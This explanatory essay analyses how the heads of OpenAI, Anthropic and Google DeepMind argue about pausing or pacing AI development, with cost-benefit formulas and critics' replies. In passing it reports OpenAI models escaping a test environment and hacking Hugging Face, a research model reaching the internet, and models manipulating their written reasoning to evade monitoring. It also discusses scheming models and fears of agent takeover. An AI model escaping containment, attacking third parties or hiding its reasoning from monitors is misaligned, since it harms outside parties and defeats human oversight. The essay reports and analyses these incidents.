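# How Altman, Amodei and Hassabis weigh the costs of slowing AI against its risks

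## What slowing AI would mean and how its costs compare with its risks

The debate over slowing AI is about how soon companies should build systems more capable than the ones they already have. A few companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. Their leaders expect to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and perhaps superintelligence, which is far more capable than any person in nearly every field. They have kept building AI despite warning that it could kill very many people or permanently take control from humanity, either through someone's misuse or by acting on its own.

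Three men have made the best-known cases for continuing to develop AI. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis ran Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the change to staff. Koray Kavukcuoglu now leads the lab and reports to Pichai. Fortune (2026) reported that he is a senior vice president, so Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive.

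### Stopping, pausing and pacing

People who argue about "slowing AI" often mean different things by it. Stopping means ending development of more capable AI with no date for resuming. Pausing means halting it for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing means continuing to build more capable AI, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Someone can reject a stop and still want pacing, as Altman and Amodei roughly did by the second half of 2026.

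In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for a pause, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers asked all labs to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new model at the time. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that covered every key developer, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and other AI work could continue. OpenAI had written that the most advanced efforts might "at some point" need to limit the growth of their computing power, and the signers replied, "That point is now." Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so to sign.

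In September 2025 the same institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. This is a pause by the definitions above because it has an end condition, but it would amount to a stop if scientists never agreed.

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 30, 2023 (date confirmed in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). The one-sentence statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request about the speed of AI development, so signing it did not commit them to slowing down.

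On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. The letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, makes one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although typical headlines, such as CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, said they did. They argued that the labs may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

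Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford as saying of the signers he had talked to, "They don't want a pause." But one signer, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping.

Amodei signed the letter. Mowshowitz's list of prominent signers includes neither Altman nor Hassabis, but OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By mid-August, the letter had 1,376 signers, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026).

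### The break-even point

A delay has a cost even if nothing would have gone wrong. Suppose that more capable AI would bring benefits worth b a year. A delay of t years then forgoes t × b. Suppose also that a catastrophe would destroy something worth L, and that the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by Δp. The delay then saves Δp × L on average. The two sides balance when

Δp = (t × b) / L

The round numbers here are illustrative, not a forecast. If AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would result in 30 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If extinction would kill 8 billion people, the delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by 0.375 percentage points (30 million divided by 8 billion) to save as many lives, on average, as it loses. A six-month pause, like the one in the 2023 letter, would have to cut it by half as much.

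Whether 0.375 percentage points is a lot depends on how high the risk is to begin with. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, a one-year delay would have to remove just under a twenty-fifth of that risk to be worthwhile, compared with more than a third for someone who puts it at 1%. If the risk is below 0.375%, no one-year delay can be worthwhile on this count, because there isn't enough risk to remove.

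The benefit, b, is easy to overstate. Existing models stay in use during a pause in training, so b covers only what better models would add. If today's models could already prevent a third of those 30 million deaths, the threshold falls to 0.25 points.

The benefits may also arrive late, since new drugs need clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients. With this lag alone, a year's delay still loses a year of benefits, only further in the future. The loss is smaller if people care less about distant benefits, if ordinary medicine would have achieved some of the same gains in the meantime, or if trials and hospitals are what really limit progress and can expand during the delay.

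Whether counting years of life instead of lives changes the threshold depends on how long the people AI saves would go on to live. Most people who die in a given year are old. If each person AI saves would gain 10 years, while the average person alive has 40 left, the delay costs 300 million years of life against 320 billion at stake, and the threshold drops to about 0.09 points. If AI could instead make the old young again, each person who died during the delay would lose as many years as each person who died in the catastrophe, and the threshold would return to 0.375 points.

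### Future generations

Counting people who do not exist yet changes the comparison most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did this for technology in general in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), before the current labs existed. On his most conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. An existential risk is one that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. For a utilitarian who counts every possible life, he wrote, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year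 delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

Almost any delay that helps at all passes such a test, which is a reason to be wary of the test. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that this kind of reasoning goes too far because it would have governments reduce existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive, and democratic governments cannot make policy that way. They add that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing more to prevent catastrophes, without this reasoning. The reasoning also applies only partly to AI, because an AI takeover might leave a civilization of AIs behind. Anyone who thinks such a civilization could have value of its own should use a smaller L.

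### Only people now alive

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the rule changes if only existing people count, a view philosophers call person-affecting. Speed then matters too, because people who die of old age before the benefits arrive get none of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, so the world without superintelligence is not safe either.

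He first compares two options, launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. That holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

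These figures are startling, but they answer a question that few people are asking. They tell against a permanent ban. They have no bearing on whether to wait a year, which depends on how fast the risk is falling. For that Bostrom derives a best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the chance of catastrophe from launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. The table gives some of his results.

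| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are longest when safety work is slow but still makes progress, because very fast work is soon finished and work that achieves nothing gives no reason to wait. Giving less weight to distant years lengthens many of the waits, and a better quality of life after launch shortens them.

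The short waits in Bostrom's table clearly depend on his assumption about death rates. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, he assumes that a constant 2.5% of people die each year. The actual figure is about 0.8%, based on 170,000 deaths a day among 8 billion people, because most deaths come late in life. The model therefore overstates deaths during a short delay roughly threefold. Using 0.8% in the same formula lengthens the wait of 8.1 months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, since the people now alive would be older and dying at a higher rate by the end of it.

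Bostrom suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the point where AGI exists, then holding back before deploying it fully. He expects safety work to go fastest at that point, because researchers can study the real system and use its help. A pause of months or a few years would therefore improve safety more then than it would earlier. He also warns that a pause that comes too early may look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again. A short pause may also become a permanent ban, so nobody fully controls the length of the pause, which is t in the break-even formula.

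Bostrom's late pause needs warning signs that people can recognize and are willing to act on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that contemplates a halt of decades, is based on the premise that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. If so, a plan to pause at the last safe moment could easily miss that moment.

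Other critics reject the terms of the calculation. The mathematician Olle Häggström (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*) objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want, and never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a gamble. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader noted that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Another defended the narrow focus, arguing that most people's behavior shows little concern for the distant future. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered, only that it may be one part of a sounder view. The 2026 paper is therefore not a retraction of the 2003 one.

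All of these calculations assume that delay lowers the risk, which it might not. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the risk that a pause itself adds. If a lab faces a risk of w for each month it stays at its current capability, and its safety knowledge grows at a rate m, a pause of δ months adds w(1 − e^(−mδ))/m of exposure, but the knowledge gained makes later development safer. If the research achieves nothing, the pause adds δ × w of exposure without making later development any safer.

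Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have each, at some point, disputed that a delay would make anyone safer. They have variously suggested that unused computing power could build up and make later progress sudden (a compute overhang), that rival states could continue developing AI anyway, and that the labs might have no good use for the extra time.

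## Sam Altman's case for gradual deployment over stopping

Altman made his fullest case for building AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT and a month before the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. He wrote that some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious, but that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential." He argued that society neither could nor should stop AGI forever, and that the safest way to reach it is to release a series of weaker systems and learn from each one.

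### The argument of 2023

Altman hoped that AGI would increase abundance, speed up the world economy, help scientists make discoveries that are now out of reach, and assist everyone with almost any mental task. He admitted that it also carried risks of misuse, "drastic accidents" and disruption to society. He added that a misaligned superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world, and so could an autocratic government that got far ahead of everyone else in building one.

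Altman concluded that stopping AI development forever is neither possible nor desirable because the benefits are so great. This argument applies only to a permanent ban. He did not estimate how much risk a temporary pause would remove, which is required for the break-even comparison.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman explained why he thought a stop was impossible. He wrote the post with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They argued that the cost of building superintelligence falls every year and more groups are trying to build it, so stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. This argument is stronger against a ban of several decades than against a pause of a year or two, because costs would not have much time to fall during a short pause.

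If AGI was coming anyway, Altman wanted it to come gradually. While systems are weak, their failures do limited damage, and people can correct them before the next system arrives. Gradual deployment also lets lawmakers see what they are regulating. He distrusted plans made without real systems to look at, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. He also wanted to avoid humanity having only one chance to get things right.

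OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, traces it to the company's worry about releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early model. He now considers that worry misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he counts among the most important things the company has worked out.

Altman also argued that safety research needs capable models to work on. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, gives an example in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He writes that OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer, which became possible only after the company had built models that reason this way. But he also reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer, more capable models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

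### Compute overhang

Altman thought AGI might be safer if it came soon. He distinguished the time until the first AGI (the "timeline") from the speed at which much more capable successors would follow it (the "takeoff"). He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff gives researchers time to solve safety problems by experiment. They thought a short timeline would make coordination easier, and would also make a slow takeoff more likely because less of a compute overhang would have built up.

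The reasoning is that chips get cheaper and more plentiful every year. If AGI arrived while they were still scarce, its developers would have to wait for new hardware before training a much larger successor or running many more copies. If it arrived ten years later, they could do either immediately because the hardware would already exist.

A pause could have a similar effect. Suppose the computing power that labs can afford for their largest training run quadruples each year. Governments then ban larger runs for two years, while chip factories keep working. When the ban ends, a lab can train a model with sixteen times the computing power of the last one. Without the ban, labs would have reached that size just as soon, but they would have built a model with four times the computing power along the way, and people could have studied it.

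In this example, the pause eliminates the intermediate model and does not make the largest one arrive any sooner. The pause helps on balance only if two years of safety work on the old model are worth more than a year with the intermediate one. The jump from the old model to the largest would be smaller if labs bought fewer chips during the ban, or if the rules let training runs grow only gradually afterward.

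In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guesses at a version of the argument based on algorithms. If researchers have already found the most efficient methods, further progress depends on buying more chips, which is slow and hard to hide. If they have not, an AI somewhat smarter than people might find those methods itself and improve very quickly without anyone noticing. On this view, pausing research is riskier than pausing chip purchases.

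### When Altman would accept slowing down

The 2023 essay leaves room for slowing. Altman thought independent auditors should examine new systems before release. He wrote that labs might at some point also need independent review before training and limits on computing power, an idea the pause letter took up. He wanted public standards for when to stop a training run, and wanted major governments to know about the largest runs. He said OpenAI would significantly change its release plans if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits. He also expected that labs would need to slow down together "at critical junctures," if only to give society time to adapt.

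In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever added two proposals. Labs could agree to limit how much the most capable AI improves each year, which would also prevent the sudden jump after a pause. An international authority, modeled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, could inspect any project above a certain size. But critics quickly noticed that Altman gave no test for recognizing when any of these points had arrived.

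### The objections of Soares and Alexander

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI takeover, commented on a draft of the essay and later published his comments alongside Altman's changes. He agreed that stopping forever is neither possible nor desirable. But he did not think releasing weak systems would help with the case that worries him most, in which AI quickly becomes far more capable and people get only one attempt at aligning it. He also thought capabilities were so far ahead of safety that researchers would have many years of useful alignment work to do during a pause. If so, safety work depends less on new models than Altman thought.

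Altman added a sentence to the essay saying that safety progress needs to increase relative to capability progress. After Soares called a promise to change plans too vague, Altman specified that he meant plans "around continuous deployment." He deleted another sentence after Soares objected that its idea would work only if early systems were already very aligned. He did not change the claim that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one. Soares concluded that Altman had reworded the essay to allow for more points of view without really engaging with the disagreements. Soares had hoped to start a back-and-forth but did not get one.

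Alexander compares the essay to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while the company goes on selling oil. He considers the objection that every barrel of oil adds to warming, while a harmless chatbot does no damage. He answers that each advance brings dangerous AI closer and leaves less time for alignment research. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had recently moved their estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which would leave researchers eight years instead of twenty, though he suspected they had overreacted.

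He also points out that Altman's argument for gradual release does not support moving fast. A company that mainly wanted society to adapt would release a model, then wait until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

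The best defense Alexander can offer for OpenAI is that a careful lab should build up a lead now and use it later, because two extra years with nearly dangerous models would teach researchers more than two extra years with chatbots. He doubts that this would work. Rivals had matched OpenAI's language models within months, so OpenAI had little lead to save. Alignment researchers told him they already had plenty of work to do on existing systems. The plan also requires companies to become more restrained just as their products become more profitable. He still welcomed the essay because it contained commitments that people could hold OpenAI to.

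### *The Intelligence Age* and the demand for compute

In 2015, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, in a blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Little of that concern appears in *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), which he published on his own site on September 23, 2024. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman thought superintelligence might arrive within a few thousand days and bring "massive prosperity," including space colonies and a repaired climate. The only harm he discussed specifically was disruption to jobs, and he expected most jobs to change slowly. He did not mention extinction or loss of control. Losey (2024), in an otherwise sympathetic review, notes that the essay touches only briefly on dangers.

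Altman warned that if the world does not build enough computing infrastructure, AI will be so scarce that people will fight wars over it and mostly the rich will use it. He never discusses a pause, but his warning implies an argument against slowing AI: if a shortage of computing power is dangerous, so is any delay in building more. But data centers can also run existing models for more people. A government could pause the training of larger models while letting companies build as many data centers as they liked, which would address the scarcity Altman fears.

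A pause would also produce a large compute overhang. Altman's two worries conflict here, because every new data center adds to the computing power that could pile up during a pause. Moneywise puts OpenAI's spending commitments on computing power at roughly $600 billion through 2030. OpenAI could reply that chips in constant use are not an overhang, but that is true only while nobody pauses. The reply also does not save the 2023 argument for short timelines, which relied on chips still being fairly scarce when AGI arrives. In *Our principles*, Altman admits that buying so much computing power looks "weird" and explains it by his belief in universal prosperity, which does not address the overhang.

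OpenAI also has a financial reason to prefer this argument. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether Altman had timed *The Intelligence Age* to help with a funding round of more than $6 billion. A long pause would also interrupt the cycle described in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, in which better AI attracts more users, whose payments fund more computing power and research.

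In 2023 Altman answered this objection by pointing to OpenAI's structure. A nonprofit governed the company and could override its commercial interests, and a cap on investors' returns limited how much they could gain from taking risks. But in October 2025 OpenAI restructured, dropped the cap, and added a note to the essay that its description of the structure was out of date. A financial motive does not make Altman's argument wrong, but it is a reason to look at what OpenAI does when safety costs it money.

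### The shift of 2026

Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risks* reports that by November 2025 OpenAI was again publicly warning of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organization that would make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needed time to catch up. In the same plan, they argued that alignment is too hard to solve quickly without AI's help. They made an automated AI researcher one of OpenAI's three main goals and said that AI might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* notes that this was more cautious than the company's autumn 2025 goal of a fully autonomous researcher by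 the same date.

In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman describes the incident as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

Alexander had guessed in 2023 that OpenAI might be counting on an incident like this, in which a fairly weak AI would do something frightening and people would then take the danger seriously. He thought such a warning would be far more useful five years before dangerous superintelligence than five months before. The incident came 20 months before OpenAI's March 2028 date for automating much of its research.

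On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. The new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to research, and the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

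OpenAI slowed down while trailing Anthropic in revenue. Its annualized revenue was roughly $40 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, according to ThePrint, which also quotes Altman as saying that getting safety right matters more than "any company's momentum." Still, OpenAI released Astra in early September, only a few weeks after announcing the pause.

Pachocki went further than Altman had. On September 6 he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer." Altman shared the essay and called it important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki also said that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI. Unlike Altman's earlier appeals to prosperity, this reason would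 weaken if the other labs slowed down too, because there would be less to defend against.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman then told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. On September 13 he publicly backed "pacing," a term Amodei had been using. He said the shift toward safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). He put no figure on the cost. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also supported independent auditors and shared standards, but said pacing did not mean an end to innovation.

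A week later OpenAI paused again. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks, like those aviation and nuclear engineers use. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it admits that it cannot yet match the rigor of those industries. Together, the two pauses lasted less than four weeks, too short to test whether a compute overhang would build up.

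### Limits on superintelligence

On November 30, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative" to continue building smarter AI, but also ask for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. When Altman rejected stopping forever in 2023, he did not make that exception.

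Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity can rank models, but it is an odd way to compare them with people, because a person's skill at guessing the next word is a poor measure of how well they think. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd that the head of one of the biggest labs complains about the speed of AI as if he could do nothing about it. Altman and Brockman answer that cautious labs will fall behind without shared rules, and they say that the September pause had "a real competitive cost."

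The table compares these steps with the conditions that Altman set out in 2023.

| Condition in the 2023 essay | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent review before training | Partly met. Altman supports outside auditors, and OpenAI is drafting guidelines for safety cases, but the labs have no shared requirement |
| Limits on the growth of computing power | Not met. OpenAI proposes limits on capability instead and has not suggested a level |
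| Public standards for stopping a training run | Partly met. OpenAI has published early guidelines of its own |
| Changing release plans if harms outweigh benefits | Partly met. Altman says OpenAI should not release a model without a credible safety case |
| Labs slowing down together at critical points | Not met. OpenAI decided on both of its pauses alone |

The unmet conditions are those that require other labs to agree, and antitrust law may complicate any agreement. Altman's own argument from May 2023 is also a problem for his new proposal. If superintelligence keeps getting cheaper to build and more groups can attempt it, a limit on its capability will become harder to enforce for the same reasons he thought a ban would. At first, inspectors might only have to watch a few companies with enormous data centers, and in 2023 he thought tracking computing power and energy use could make this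 workable. But a limit meant to keep people in control would have to last long after superintelligence had become cheap to build.

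## Dario Amodei's move from ruling out a slowdown to asking for one

In October 2024, a few weeks after Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both essays predict a much richer and healthier world, but Amodei's goes into far more detail about how quickly it could arrive. He dislikes the term AGI and instead writes about "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run in millions of copies.

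### Returns to intelligence

Amodei asks how much being smarter speeds up a given task, and what holds the task back once intelligence is plentiful. This is a question about marginal returns. An extra pilot does little for an air force that has run out of planes, so economists would say that the marginal returns to pilots are low.

Amodei lists five limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, no matter how intelligent the biologist is. Sometimes the necessary data does not exist. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow things down. Nothing can get around the laws of physics. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace slow experiments on animals.

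Amodei thinks returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. This suggests to him that biology lacks insight more than money or equipment. Many discoveries also don't depend on each other, so many AI systems could research them at the same time.

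He guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. But he is very skeptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments can't begin until earlier ones have finished, and each takes a minimum amount of time.

Amodei thinks that in those 5 to 10 years, cancer deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more and the human lifespan could double to about 150. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing countries' economies would grow by 20% a year.

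If he is right about ten years of progress per year, postponing powerful AI by one year would leave medicine about nine years behind where it would have been, since ordinary research would still make one year of progress in the meantime. Each cure would arrive about eleven months late. Slowing down after powerful AI arrives would delay cures much less, because once experiments and trials limit progress, an AI ten times smarter won't produce cures ten times sooner. Amodei does not draw this conclusion, though he says in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

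He also explains that he usually writes about risks because he thinks work on them makes more difference. Market forces make AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable to him, while the risks depend on what people do. This premise is slightly awkward for an opponent of delay, because if the benefits are coming anyway, a delay mostly postpones them.

He is less confident that AI will help democracy, because it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then share the benefits with countries that support it. The advice to scale quickly is the closest he comes to discussing the pace of development. He ends the essay with jobs, meaning and the values of a good society, and never argues against stopping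 or pausing AI.

### Why he called a slowdown "untenable"

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that powerful AI could be only one or two years away. He rejects the claim that AI will inevitably turn against people but thinks it could, because models are already unpredictable and hard to control. Yet he calls the idea of stopping "or even substantially slowing" the technology "fundamentally untenable."

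Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is very simple, so a company that held back would barely delay it, because other companies would soon build it. Even if every company in the democratic world stopped or slowed down, he says, authoritarian states would keep going, because AI is too valuable for them to give up and nobody can force them to.

The point about other companies is a good reason for one lab not to stop alone, but it does not apply to a law that binds every lab. The point about authoritarian states applies to such a law only if the slowdown lasts longer than the democracies' lead. The method for building powerful AI may be simple, but the chips and the tools for making them are scarce. In the same essay, Amodei calls these the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI and says China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity.

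He allows one exception, which depends on that scarcity. He argues that if democracies refuse to sell chips and chipmaking tools to autocracies, they gain a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully while staying comfortably ahead. Industry standards and regulation would govern the race among their own companies. He thinks the buffer could last a few years at most, because the autocracies would eventually make their own chips. Anthropic argues similarly in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

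In January, Amodei wanted laws that required little more than transparency, but he also saw a "decent chance" that much stronger action would eventually be justified if clearer evidence of danger appeared.

By June, Amodei thought the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable." His main example was the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), he now wanted outside testing of powerful models and government authority to block or reverse the release of any that posed unacceptable risks.

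### What changed his mind about pace

In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for a slowdown, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of AI agents could take over the entire internet.

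In 2024, Amodei expected recursive self-improvement to matter less than people imagined, because the need for experiments and other practical limits would hold back its effects on science. That may still be true of medicine. But AI research happens mostly on computers and doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or follow patients over time, so those limits offer less protection against AI quickly becoming more dangerous.

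Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight." He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment.

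His account of 2023 is open to dispute. Soares thought at the time that researchers had years of useful work ahead of them, and alignment researchers told Alexander much the same. Amodei writes in his January essay that Anthropic has worked on steering models since it was founded and has used some of its methods for years, so it evidently learned something from the "bacteria".

His case is stronger as a comparison. Researchers probably learn more about scheming from a month studying a model that schemes than from a month studying one that can't. Bostrom favors a late pause for a similar reason. But waiting uses up time. If catastrophic swarms could be 6 to 12 months away, a slowdown that starts now has to take effect very quickly to gain a year or two.

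Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab takes in embedded evaluators, outsiders with the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei suggests METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and committed Anthropic to this step whatever its rivals did.
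2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for this because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can report a broken promise but cannot fine the company or halt a training run.

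### The laws and delays of Part 2

Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly answers Karpf by asking for laws. He published it on November 30, the same day as Altman and Brockman's post. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

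He proposes five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes many of the details:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to complete one each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside groups would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
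- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government could block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

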